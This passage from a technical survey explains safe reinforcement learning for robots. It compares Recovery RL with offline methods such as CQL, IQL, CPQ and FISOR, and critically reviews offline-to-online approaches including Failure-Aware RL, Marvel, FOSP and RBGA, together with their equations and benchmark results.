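Neither SEVI nor Li and colleagues' Failure-Aware RL relabels actions, so the task policy learns from the actions the robot executed, including those chosen by the recovery policy. This seems to contradict the 2020 result that Recovery RL rarely succeeds without relabelling. The two later methods may succeed without it because they start the task policy from successful demonstrations, which contain good actions for many of the states where it would otherwise keep proposing bad ones. Recovery RL also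 had demonstrations in Object Extraction, but used them only to pretrain the task policy's Q-function. Neither later paper reports a test with relabelling, so this explanation remains a guess. Shithil and Liu do report that, early in training, control can switch repeatedly between the two policies near a failure because the task policy keeps proposing actions that the critic rejects.

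## How Recovery RL differs from offline reinforcement learning

Recovery RL pretrains the safety critic and the recovery policy on recorded data, but the task policy learns online. If training stopped after pretraining, the robot could back away from obstacles but would have no policy for reaching its target. Offline reinforcement learning has no online phase, so it would already have produced a finished task policy from the recorded data.

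| | Recovery RL | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns from the data | Safety critic and recovery policy | Task policy and its value functions |
| What the data must contain | Many kinds of violation; no successes needed | Good task behaviour, at least in pieces that fit together |
| Whether interaction follows | Yes, the task policy trains on the robot | No |
| Where errors do harm | During online training, as collisions or as blocked useful actions | At deployment, when the robot carries out an action whose value the program overestimated |
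| What corrects the errors | The robot's own new experience | Nothing, until somebody records more data |

The same recordings rarely suit both Recovery RL and offline reinforcement learning. The script that recorded the da Vinci data steered the arm into obstacles, so an offline method would have few examples of the arm reaching its target to learn from. Object Extraction is a borderline case, because Thananjeyan and colleagues also supplied 1,000 transitions of task demonstrations to pretrain the task policy's Q-function, though the policy still learned mostly online.

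The abbreviation RRL can add to the confusion because it also stands for reincarnating reinforcement learning, which reuses earlier computation, such as a previously trained policy, instead of starting from scratch. A third RRL trains robots from camera images using features from ResNet, an image-recognition network. Unlike Recovery RL, neither is a method for avoiding collisions.

### Conservative Q-learning

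Ordinary Q-learning fits each estimate to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. On a fixed dataset, the action that looks best is often missing from the data, and the network overestimates its value. A robot that trains online would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. A safety critic makes the same error in the opposite direction when it underestimates risk.

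Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the estimates for such actions. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

where y is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose, and the second raises them for recorded actions. Conservative Safety Critics use the same objective with the sign of α reversed.

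Suppose that in one state, 90% of the recorded actions turn left and 10% go straight, while the current policy gives each a probability of 50%. With α = 1 and a separate value for every action, one update puts the estimate for going straight 4 points below its target and the estimate for turning left 0.44 points above. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the estimates average 1.78 points too low.

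Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value, although the estimate for a single action can be too high. Without the second term, every estimate would be a lower bound, but a much looser one. The proof requires a smaller α as the dataset grows. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action occurs in the data at every recorded state. A finite dataset cannot meet this assumption for an arm with continuous commands.

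In the CQL paper's tests, CQL often earned two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, but it does worse on data that looks unlike good behaviour. When *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings of two simulated walking robots with random ones, CQL performed worse as the random share grew. This happens because CQL underestimates a policy's value by the sum over actions of $(\pi-\beta)^2/\beta$, where π and β are an action's probabilities under the policy and in the recordings. A good policy differs greatly from random recordings, so CQL penalises it heavily.

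### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid estimating the value of unrecorded actions altogether. Their method, IQL, trains two functions in alternation:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

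The first line is the expectile loss that V-OCBF also uses. With τ above 0.5, it moves V(s) towards the value of the better recorded actions in state s. The second line uses V as the value of the next state, so training doesn't have to search over possible next actions.

Training two functions, Q and V, keeps lucky outcomes from making an action look better than it is. Suppose a robot has two equally common recorded actions in one state. Driving through a puddle gives a return of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while driving around it always gives 0.7. Taking an expectile with τ = 0.9 directly over the outcomes would give the puddle a value of 0.9, so the robot would prefer it. In IQL, Q first averages each action's outcomes, which gives 0.5 for the puddle and 0.7 for the detour. V then takes the expectile of these two values, which is 0.68.

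A third loss extracts the policy by copying recorded actions with unequal weights:

$$L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\big(\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

With η = 0, this is plain behaviour cloning. With η = 10, the detour counts about seven times as much as the puddle.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1, without exceeding it. The policy can still outperform every recorded run by stitching parts of different runs together. If one run goes well from the door to the table and another from the table to the window, V passes the value of the second run back to the first. In practice, τ is usually much lower than 1, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as typical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over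 actions the data does not support. However, this protection applies only during training. The finished policy is a network with continuous outputs, so on the robot it can still produce a command that lies between two recorded ones.

### The recovery policy as an unprotected offline problem

Pretraining the recovery policy is a small offline reinforcement learning problem. The dataset is fixed, the reward is the negative of the collision label, and the policy should choose the actions that lead to the fewest discounted collisions. Recovery RL uses only the more pessimistic of two critics' estimates, without CQL's penalty or IQL's restriction to recorded actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggested using ideas from offline reinforcement learning to improve this pretraining in future work.

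Some successors have adopted the idea. DEA-RRL, for example, trains its recovery critic with an expectile loss. But adding either protection to the original method could backfire because of how Thananjeyan and colleagues collected their data. When the da Vinci robot's arm was near an obstacle, almost every recorded action moved it closer. A method restricted to recorded actions would have to choose the least bad of these. A penalty on rare actions would raise the estimated risk of turning away, since the data-collection script hardly ever did so.

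A network trained without the protections has to extrapolate that a move in the opposite direction is safer, which is often correct in open space. An engineer who wants the protections should therefore also record escapes, as Li and colleagues did for Failure-Aware RL.

### Learning a task policy under a cost limit

Offline safe reinforcement learning learns the whole task policy from fixed data under a limit l on collisions or other costs. It usually adds a second constraint to the constrained Markov decision process:

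$$\max_\pi\;V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le l,\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$$

The second constraint keeps the policy π close to the recorded behaviour $\pi_\beta$, because the estimates become unreliable further away. The two constraints conflict if the recordings come from a reckless driver.

Constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats actions unlike the recorded ones as unsafe. When it computes reward targets, it leaves out actions whose estimated risk is too high, so a dangerous shortcut cannot raise the estimated value of the states before it.

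Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested CPQ and six other methods in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their collection of datasets, DSRL, contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including steering around hazards, walking below a speed limit and driving in traffic. They generated the data by training policies online under different cost limits, then removed trajectories with similar reward and cost to keep the data varied.

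For each task, they trained every method with three cost limits and three random seeds, and ran 20 test episodes for each combination. The table gives the average cost for five of the methods as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 means the average cost exceeded the limit. The normalised reward is in brackets.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
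|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on all runs | 3.03 (0.46) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) |
| Behaviour cloning on safe runs only | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) |
| BCQ, an offline Q-learning method, with a cost penalty | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) |
| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) |

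In the first two suites, behaviour cloning on safe runs was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost below the limit. CPQ was especially erratic. In one task, a simulated car had more than 12 times the permitted cost, while in MetaDrive CPQ's cost was almost zero because its policies accomplished almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to errors in the estimated cost. If the estimate is slightly too low, the penalty disappears and the policy becomes unsafe, while an estimate that is too high makes the policy too cautious.

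They also relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and successful, and this made CPQ's reward fall sharply and its cost rise in the Safety Gymnasium tasks. This matters for real robots because a collision detector may miss some collisions. More data lowered the cost for most methods.

Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, and they acknowledge that tuning without interaction is an open problem. An engineer who did the same on a physical robot would no longer be working offline, and each trial could end in a collision.

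### Separating feasible from infeasible states

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, object to limits on expected cost because they permit some violations. Their method, FISOR, aims for zero violations. It first works out from which states this is possible, using a reachability value with the sign reversed:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_t\,h(s_t)$$

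Here h is positive in forbidden states and at most zero elsewhere, so a state is feasible if its value is at most zero and a dead end otherwise.

Setting the limit on expected cost to zero works badly when a neural network estimates that cost. A perfectly safe policy has an expected cost of zero, so overestimating it by 0.01 makes the policy look unsafe. $V_h^*$ can be well below zero in a safe state, so the same error usually doesn't make the state look unsafe.

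FISOR learns the value from recordings with a reversed expectile loss, which moves the estimate towards the safest recorded actions. It then trains the policy. In feasible states, the policy learns to copy the recorded actions that stay within the feasible region, with more weight on those with higher reward. In infeasible states, the training ignores reward and favours the actions that reduce the violation most.

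The policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It can represent two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A simple network that outputs their average might steer the robot into the obstacle.

Zheng and colleagues trained the feasibility value, the reward value and the policy separately, so that errors in one would not destabilise the others. They report that FISOR was the only method they tested that met the safety requirement in every task on the DSRL benchmark, and that it earned the highest return in most. The safety result comes from simulated tests, although they describe it as a guarantee.

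Randomness also makes the aim of zero violations harder to meet, because the loss averages an action's value over the outcomes that followed it. If nine outcomes in ten have a value of −1 and the tenth is a collision with a value of +1, the average is −0.8 and the action counts as safe. V-OCBF learns a similar value but uses it to filter another policy's actions.

### Collision samples in indoor navigation

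In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added collisions to IQL's training data for a wheeled robot that must cross a cluttered room without a map. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner, receives the direction and distance to its goal, and sets its speed and turning rate five times a second.

A previously trained policy generated 200,000 transitions in a simulated room of 10 by 10 metres. Nine in ten came from runs that reached the goal, and the rest came from runs that ended in a collision. IQL's value functions learned from both kinds of run, while its policy copied only the successful ones.

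This separation addresses a weakness in IQL's policy loss, which never gives an action zero weight. With η = 1, as in this study, an action valued one point below V still has a weight of 0.37, so a policy trained on collision runs partly learns to imitate the crash. Wang and colleagues also kept collisions rare in training, at 1.5% of each batch for the value functions, or about four transitions in 256.

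They tested each policy on 50 routes in each of three simulated rooms, in three trials. The table gives averages over all rooms, with the reported spread for collisions.

| Method | Value functions learn from | Policy learns from | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none used | successes | 82.2% | 13.1% ± 3.7 |
| IQL, successes only | successes | successes | 83.3% | 12.3% ± 2.7 |
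| IQL, all data mixed | both | both | 80.8% | 14.8% ± 3.0 |
| IQL, separated data | both | successes | 85.3% | 10.9% ± 1.6 |

The methods rank in the predicted order, but the differences are small and the spreads overlap. Across 450 runs, the percentages correspond to 59 collisions for behaviour cloning and 49 for the separated method, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The fairest test of the collision data is the comparison with IQL trained only on successes, where the gap is just 1.4 percentage points.

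The percentages for the two ordinary versions of IQL also do not correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 150 per room. Wang and colleagues probably averaged them over a different number of trials, which makes the comparison less exact.

They report that in tests on real robots, the separated method guided a wheeled Turtlebot2 through three scenes and a four-legged Unitree Go2 through a fourth without a collision, while the other methods collided or got stuck. They do not give the number of runs. The Go2 also avoided a pedestrian who stepped into its path.

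The small gain may come from how the method uses what it learned about collisions. The value functions only set how strongly the policy copies each successful action, and the robot does not use them after training, but Recovery RL uses its safety critic before every action.

### Whether offline learning is safe because the robot stays still

Researchers often present offline learning as the safe option because the robot does not move while it learns. This is true of training, when even a disastrous policy cannot cause a collision. Zheng and colleagues carefully write that only the final policy needs safety guarantees in the offline setting.

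The claim does not hold for that final policy. Kumar and colleagues note that offline training never evaluates unrecorded states, yet the policy may enter them once it runs. A slightly unusual action leads to a slightly unusual position, where the next action is less reliable. If the policy had a 1% chance of leaving the states covered by the data at each step, it would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in the 200 steps that Wang and colleagues allowed per run.

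In these experiments, the separated method's collision rate varied widely between rooms. It collided in 4.7% of runs in the room that supplied the data, 25.3% in the most difficult new room, and 2.7% in the other new room. An unfamiliar room is therefore not always more dangerous, but the rate in the original room did not predict the rate in either new room well.

With an offline method, the danger therefore comes when the robot is first used rather than during training. An engineer should run a new offline policy as cautiously as an untrained one, at low speed and with a person at the emergency stop. If the policy no longer learns, the robot will also repeat its mistakes, and may hit the same table leg every time it passes.

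The two approaches can also be combined, with an offline method supplying the task policy and a separately trained safety critic and recovery policy supervising it on the robot. The DEA-RRL experiments came close to this in simulation by adding a frozen critic and recovery policy to a finished task policy.

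## Improving an offline-trained policy on the robot

Offline-to-online learning lets a pretrained policy keep improving on the robot, where each collision or missed target adds to the training data. It also makes the robot start exploring.

A pretrained policy usually collides less at first than an untrained one because it has copied movements that mostly worked. When pushing an object around a wall, for example, a pretrained arm roughly follows the recorded route, whereas an untrained arm moves almost at random. But the pretrained arm has to try variations to find a better route, and some of them hit the wall. Online updates can also make the policy worse before they improve it.

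### What goes wrong when online training starts

The simplest approach, called fine-tuning, is to load the offline policy and its value functions into an online algorithm and continue training. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested it in simulated tasks where the average cost per episode must stay at or below 20. In BallCircle, a ball earns reward for rolling around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted zone. The offline policy had a return of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates, the return had dropped to 55 and the cost to zero. After 500 updates of three episodes each, the return was 177, compared with 242 for a policy trained from scratch.

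In HalfCheetah, where a simulated runner has to stay below a speed limit, the same approach made the policy too risky instead of too cautious. The cost rose from 17 to 181 after 800 updates and only later fell back below the cost limit.

One cause is that offline methods deliberately distort the value estimates to keep the policy near the recorded data. CPQ, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their pretraining, raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the data. Most recorded actions had no cost, so the estimates ended up low for familiar actions and high for all others. The online algorithm's objective doesn't include this distortion, so it corrects the estimates for actions the robot tries and leaves the others unchanged. This can change the ranking of the actions within a few updates, and the policy can change just as abruptly because it follows that ranking.

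The ranking can also be wrong from the start. Chen and colleagues compared the estimated returns with the policy's actual returns, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. For recorded actions in BallCircle, the correlation was −0.39, so better actions tended to have lower estimates. Updates based on such estimates make the policy worse until new data correct the estimates.

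Fine-tuning can also erase good behaviour because one network chooses the actions in every state. An update that improves how the arm approaches the target may also change how it passes the wall, and the few episodes collected so far may not include the wall. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained manipulation policies with three standard safe algorithms. On a puck-pushing task, the resulting policies had average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. Li and colleagues suspect that the standard algorithms' objectives moved the policies away from what they had learned offline.

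The penalty for collisions may also start at the wrong strength. Lagrangian relaxation usually adjusts λ, its weight on the estimated cost, after each round of training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)$$

C is the latest cost, d is the limit and η is the step size. In BallCircle, one offline method finished with a λ of about 1,500, while the online algorithm needed about 0.65. Suppose an engineer started online training with λ at 1,500, η at 0.01 and d at 20. Even if the cost fell to zero, λ would drop by only 0.2 per update and take about 7,500 updates to reach 0.65. Until then, cost would outweigh reward almost completely. Starting λ at zero instead removes the penalty just as exploration begins, and Chen and colleagues found that this led to significant violations.

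### Failure-Aware RL

Li and colleagues avoid a change of objective by using the same one offline and online. They build on Uni-O4, an earlier offline-to-online method that takes its objective from PPO, a common online algorithm:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w\,A,\;\text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

The advantage A is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. The ratio w is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. This limits how much the policy can unlearn in one update but does not stop the robot from trying something dangerous.

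Li and colleagues pretrain a task policy, a safety critic and a recovery policy on demonstrations of successes, escapes and failures. The safety critic is a world model that predicts what the next few actions would lead to. The recovery policy learns first by behaviour cloning and then by offline reinforcement learning. Online training then changes only the task policy. Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because they expect too few failures online to retrain it, and they found that keeping it fixed made exploration safer.

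Before each action, the program looks ahead as follows:

1. The world model compresses the current state into a latent state.
2. It predicts whether the proposed action violates a constraint.
3. It predicts the next latent state and converts it back into an ordinary state.
4. The task policy chooses its next action for that predicted state.
5. The program repeats the prediction for H steps and adds up the results.

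The sum discounts later violations:

$$C_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\;\hat C(z_{t+i},a_{t+i})$$

$\hat C$ is the predicted violation for latent state z and action a. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9 and the model predicts 0 for the proposed action, 0.05 for the next and 0.3 for the one after. The discounted sum is 0.29, so with a threshold of 0.2 the recovery policy would take over.

Recovery RL's safety critic compresses this calculation into one number, which it has to relearn whenever the task policy changes. The world model calls the current task policy at every predicted step, so its forecast reflects changes in the policy even though the model itself is fixed. However, each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and the model cannot predict a collision more than H steps ahead.

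The task policy's training data also includes the recovery policy's actions. PPO assumes that the old task policy chose every action in that data, and Li and colleagues describe no correction for the ones the recovery policy chose.

### How many failures remained

To test the method, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, which has four simulated robot-arm tasks. During a million steps of fine-tuning, Failure-Aware RL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than Uni-O4 alone, and 65.8% fewer in the best case. They then replaced one component at a time. The table gives the number of episodes with a failure and the reported spread.

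| Task | What counts as a failure | Failure-Aware RL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner in place of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | The puck leaves the workspace | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | The ball rolls out of bounds | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | The object hits a wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
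| Obstructed Push | Something hits a vase | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

The world model clearly outperformed Recovery RL's critic in Bounded Soccer, where it nearly halved the failures, and in Fragile Push Wall, where it prevented about a fifth. In Bounded Push and Obstructed Push, the spreads overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only the critic. Li and colleagues do not mention Recovery RL's action relabelling, or whether the critic kept learning online as in the original method.

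The planner used the world model to simulate many action sequences, discarded those above the risk threshold, and chose the one with the highest return. It had more failures than the learned recovery policy in every task, though in two of them the spreads overlap again. By contrast, Recovery RL's planner did much better than its learned policy in Object Extraction, possibly because that planner minimised risk and the learned policy had no demonstrations of escapes.

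Even the lowest count is far too high for fragile hardware. In Fragile Push Wall, a failure still occurred about once every 295 steps. At that rate, Li and colleagues' real arm, which acts about five times a second, would break about one object a minute.

The real arm trained for far less time, with 50 episodes per task. It pushed an object around a wall, pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf. Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4. This figure appears to be based on the number of state-action pairs in failure, not the number of failed episodes. An object that stays pressed against the wall for five steps would count as five failures, so part of the reduction may come from shorter failures rather than fewer.

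The Failure-Aware RL paper also reports that performance rose by 11.3%. Its returns show that this is the method's average gain over its own starting point. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained 15.0%. Failure-Aware RL finished with the higher return in two of the three tasks, but it had also started higher, and the spreads of the final returns overlap in all three. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preventing failures did not noticeably hold back learning, but it does not show that preventing them improved learning.

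### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about reward:

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\;\ge\;\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\bar p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

The left side is the improvement with recovery, and $\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}$ is the improvement without it. $\bar p$ is the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, $\delta$ is how much more advantage safe actions have than risky ones, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the probability that the recovery policy's action is risky. The last term is a loss that grows with $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$. Recovery therefore helps most when the task policy often proposes risky actions, those actions have much less advantage than safe ones, and the recovery policy rarely chooses risky actions.

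The inequality does not limit the number of failures, and it depends on strong assumptions. The recovery policy has to offer a safe action with high probability in every state, which is impossible in a dead end. Safe actions also have to be better for the task than risky ones, on average, in every state where both are available. This second assumption often holds when a failure ends the episode, but it fails when the risky action is a shortcut past the vase that usually succeeds.

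The proof also defines the baseline improvement as the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, which is zero by the definition of advantage. The theorem therefore compares the actions the robot carries out with and without recovery, and does not show that the task policy learns faster.

### Marvel: correcting the estimates and the penalty

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, has no recovery policy. It tries to repair the value estimates and the penalty so that ordinary fine-tuning works.

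The repair of the estimates takes place before the robot moves. Marvel keeps the offline policy π₀ fixed and retrains its value functions on the same recordings, without the distortion that the offline method added. For the cost, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat Q_c(s',a')-\alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Apart from the logarithm term, this is the usual target, the present cost plus the discounted future cost. The logarithm term raises the cost estimate where the policy is uncertain. An action with probability 0.5 adds $0.69\alpha_c$, and one with probability 0.01 adds $4.6\alpha_c$. The reward estimates include the same term with a larger weight, which encourages the robot to explore where the policy is uncertain.

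Chen and colleagues prove that the part of the error inherited from the offline method is multiplied by γ with each round of retraining. At γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Another part depends on how well the recordings cover the policy's behaviour, and retraining does not remove it.

The measurements show both effects. For recorded actions in BallCircle, the rank correlation rose from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. For randomly chosen starting states and actions, many of them probably unfamiliar, the correlation for cost reached only 0.36 in BallCircle and 0.13 in a second task, CarRun. In CarRun, Marvel therefore ranks the dangers of unfamiliar actions little better than chance, and these are the actions that exploration adds. Chen and colleagues found that the retrained estimates for such actions tend to be too optimistic,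 which they welcome because it makes the robot explore more.

The penalty then has to catch the resulting violations. Marvel sets λ with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\tilde e+I+K_D\,D\big)$$

$\tilde e$ is the smoothed excess of the cost over its limit, I accumulates the excess over time, and D measures how fast the cost is rising. The $\tilde e$ and D terms react immediately, so λ can move quickly from a bad initial value towards the right one. Marvel also increases the gain $K_P$ while the cost is above the limit and reduces it while the cost is below, which damps the swings around the limit.

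In BallCircle, Marvel reached a return of 580 at a cost of 19 after 100 updates, compared with 55 for simple fine-tuning. In CarRun, Marvel reduced the offline policy's cost from 72 to 17 with almost no loss of return. The repaired estimates seem to matter most for reward, because simple fine-tuning still stagnated when Chen and colleagues gave it the same PID controller. With the repaired estimates and the usual rule for λ, the cost stayed too high for much longer.

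Marvel did not always perform best. In AntCircle, a method that keeps the offline policy alongside a new one finished with a higher return while also staying within the cost limit. When Chen and colleagues pretrained with a different offline method in CarRun, Marvel's cost was still 60 after 100 updates, three times the limit. They also acknowledge that the cost can spike when fine-tuning begins. The controller reacts to violations after they happen, so it can bring the average cost back within the limit but cannot prevent the first collision. All the tests were in simulation, and the costs in the tasks described here come from leaving a zone or moving too fast, not from collisions.

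### FOSP: learning from images in unfamiliar scenes

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) addresses robots that meet new obstacles after offline training. The method learns a world model from camera images and trains the policy partly on runs generated by that model, so fine-tuning needs fewer real runs.

During offline training, a separate network estimates the probability u that the policy will stay free of violations from a given state. The training favours recorded actions with high reward when u is high and those that reduce the cost when u is low. As in implicit Q-learning, an expectile loss keeps the value estimates close to the recorded actions.

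To avoid unlearning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. Both propose an action in each state, and the program picks one at random with probabilities that depend on a score:

$$P_k=\frac{\exp(S_k/\alpha)}{\exp(S_{\text{old}}/\alpha)+\exp(S_{\text{new}}/\alpha)},\qquad S=\frac{Q}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q^c}{C_{\max}}$$

An action's score is its expected reward minus its expected cost, each divided by its largest possible value. If the old policy's action scores 0.30, the new policy's scores 0.25, and α is 0.1, the robot takes the old policy's action 62% of the time. The robot takes the new policy's actions more often as their scores improve.

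The random choice gives only weak protection against a single collision, so most of the safety has to come from the policies themselves. In a long episode with γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted cost is about 100 times the cost of one violation. A guaranteed collision therefore lowers an action's score by at most 0.01. With α = 0.1, that reduces the chance of choosing the action over an otherwise equal one from 50% to 47.5%.

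Cao and colleagues tested FOSP in five simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards and vases. Half a million steps of fine-tuning reduced the cost per episode in every task, in one case from 18.1 to 0.1. After fine-tuning, FOSP had an average reward of about 16 and an average cost of 0.54, compared with about 7 and 0.91 for a version of Recovery RL that also learns a model. These costs were measured at the end of training, so they do not show how many collisions occurred during training.

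The mix of safe and unsafe runs in the recordings also mattered. When too many were safe, the final policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, and when too many were unsafe, it became too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model predicting costs badly when one kind of run is scarce.

FOSP was then fine-tuned on a real Franka arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. A person had recorded 200 runs by remote control, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. The test scenes added obstacles or changed the shape of the obstacles or the target. Each scene had 20 runs at each stage.

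Before fine-tuning, the arm hit an obstacle in 32 of 60 runs. During fine-tuning, it still collided in 40–45% of runs. After 40 gradient steps, it collided in 14 of 60 runs, and its success rate had risen from 20–40% to 50–65%. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the arm still hit something in almost a quarter of its runs, and Cao and colleagues tested no other method on the arm.

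### Choosing actions by the cost budget that remains

Most of these methods limit the average cost over episodes. Neither Marvel nor FOSP takes into account how much cost the robot has already incurred within an episode. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds this information. Its method, Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration, lets a fixed offline policy, the guide, share control with a new policy that learns online.

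The program starts each episode with a budget equal to the cost limit and subtracts each cost as it occurs. Early in the episode, the guide and learner policies each propose an action, and a critic estimates the remaining cost of each action if the learner takes over afterwards. The robot executes the guide's action if its estimated cost is within the remaining budget and exceeds that of the learner's action by no more than a margin ζ. Otherwise, it executes the learner's action if that is within the budget. If neither action is within the budget, it executes the one with the lower estimate.

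Suppose the limit is 30, the robot has used 22, leaving a budget of 8, and the margin ζ is 1. If the critic estimates 6 for the guide and 5.5 for the learner, the guide acts. If the guide's estimate is 7, it exceeds the learner's by more than ζ, so the learner acts. If the robot had already used 26, neither action would fit the remaining 4, and the learner would act because its estimate is lower.

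The guide's role shrinks during training. At the start of each episode, the program draws at random how many steps the guide may take part in, up to a maximum $H_i$ that falls to zero 40% of the way through training. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the combined policy π can overshoot the limit. Let X be the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit d, or zero if it does not. Then

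$$X(\pi)\;\le\;X(\pi_o)+G\,(\zeta+2\varepsilon_C),\qquad G=\sum_{t=0}^{H_i-1}\gamma^t\left(1-\frac{t+1}{H_i+1}\right)$$

Here $\pi_o$ is the learner on its own, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the critic's largest error on the two proposed actions. The error counts twice because the critic may underestimate the guide's cost and overestimate the learner's. The term in large brackets in G is the probability that the guide may still act at step t.

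Without discounting, G equals half of $H_i$. In the main experiments, $H_i$ starts at 75 and ζ is 1, so the last term starts at 37.5 times $(1+2\varepsilon_C)$. Even with a perfect critic and a learner that stays within the limit of 30, the bound on expected cost is 67.5. If the critic is off by 0.5, the bound rises to 105. The term falls to zero once the guide is no longer used, but the bound then equals the learner's own cost, which the bound does not limit at any stage.

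The bound also assumes that the learner and the critic do not change during an episode. In the experiments, the program updated both every eight steps, or about nine times in a 75-step episode. Yu and colleagues derive a longer bound for this case, which adds a term for any increase in expected cost due to the updates. They note that an accurate critic alone does not control this term.

The budget rule needs a trained critic, so it is inactive at first. Learning starts only after 500,000 transitions, and the rule takes effect 2,000 updates later, so more than 6,600 full episodes run without its protection. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but on a robot it would come when protection matters most.

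In simulated tasks where two robot hands pass or throw a ball, Yu and colleagues report that their method performed best of those they compared, with costs close to the limit. The cost in these tasks measures index-finger joints bending beyond a permitted range, and it took longer to fall below the limit when the budget rule was switched off. Two other tasks are closer to collision avoidance because a mobile robot has to keep its base out of a zone beside a cabinet or between two platforms. On a real arm and hand, Yu and colleagues only ran a policy already trained in simulation.

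A budget suits wear that adds up gradually. If the limit is zero collisions, nearly every estimated cost exceeds the budget, so the rule picks the action with the lower estimate.

### Choosing a method

Failure-Aware RL is a good first choice if the robot handles objects on a table and the engineer can record successes, escapes and failures. It is the only one of these four methods with a comparison of failures during training on a real arm, but it needs a way to track the objects. Shithil and Liu's SEVI is a good alternative if the robot is likely to meet unfamiliar states, because it also hands over control when its critic is uncertain.

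FOSP is the closest match if the robot sees only camera images and its surroundings change. The engineer should record a balanced mix of safe and unsafe runs and use soft obstacles, given how often the real arm still collided during fine-tuning.

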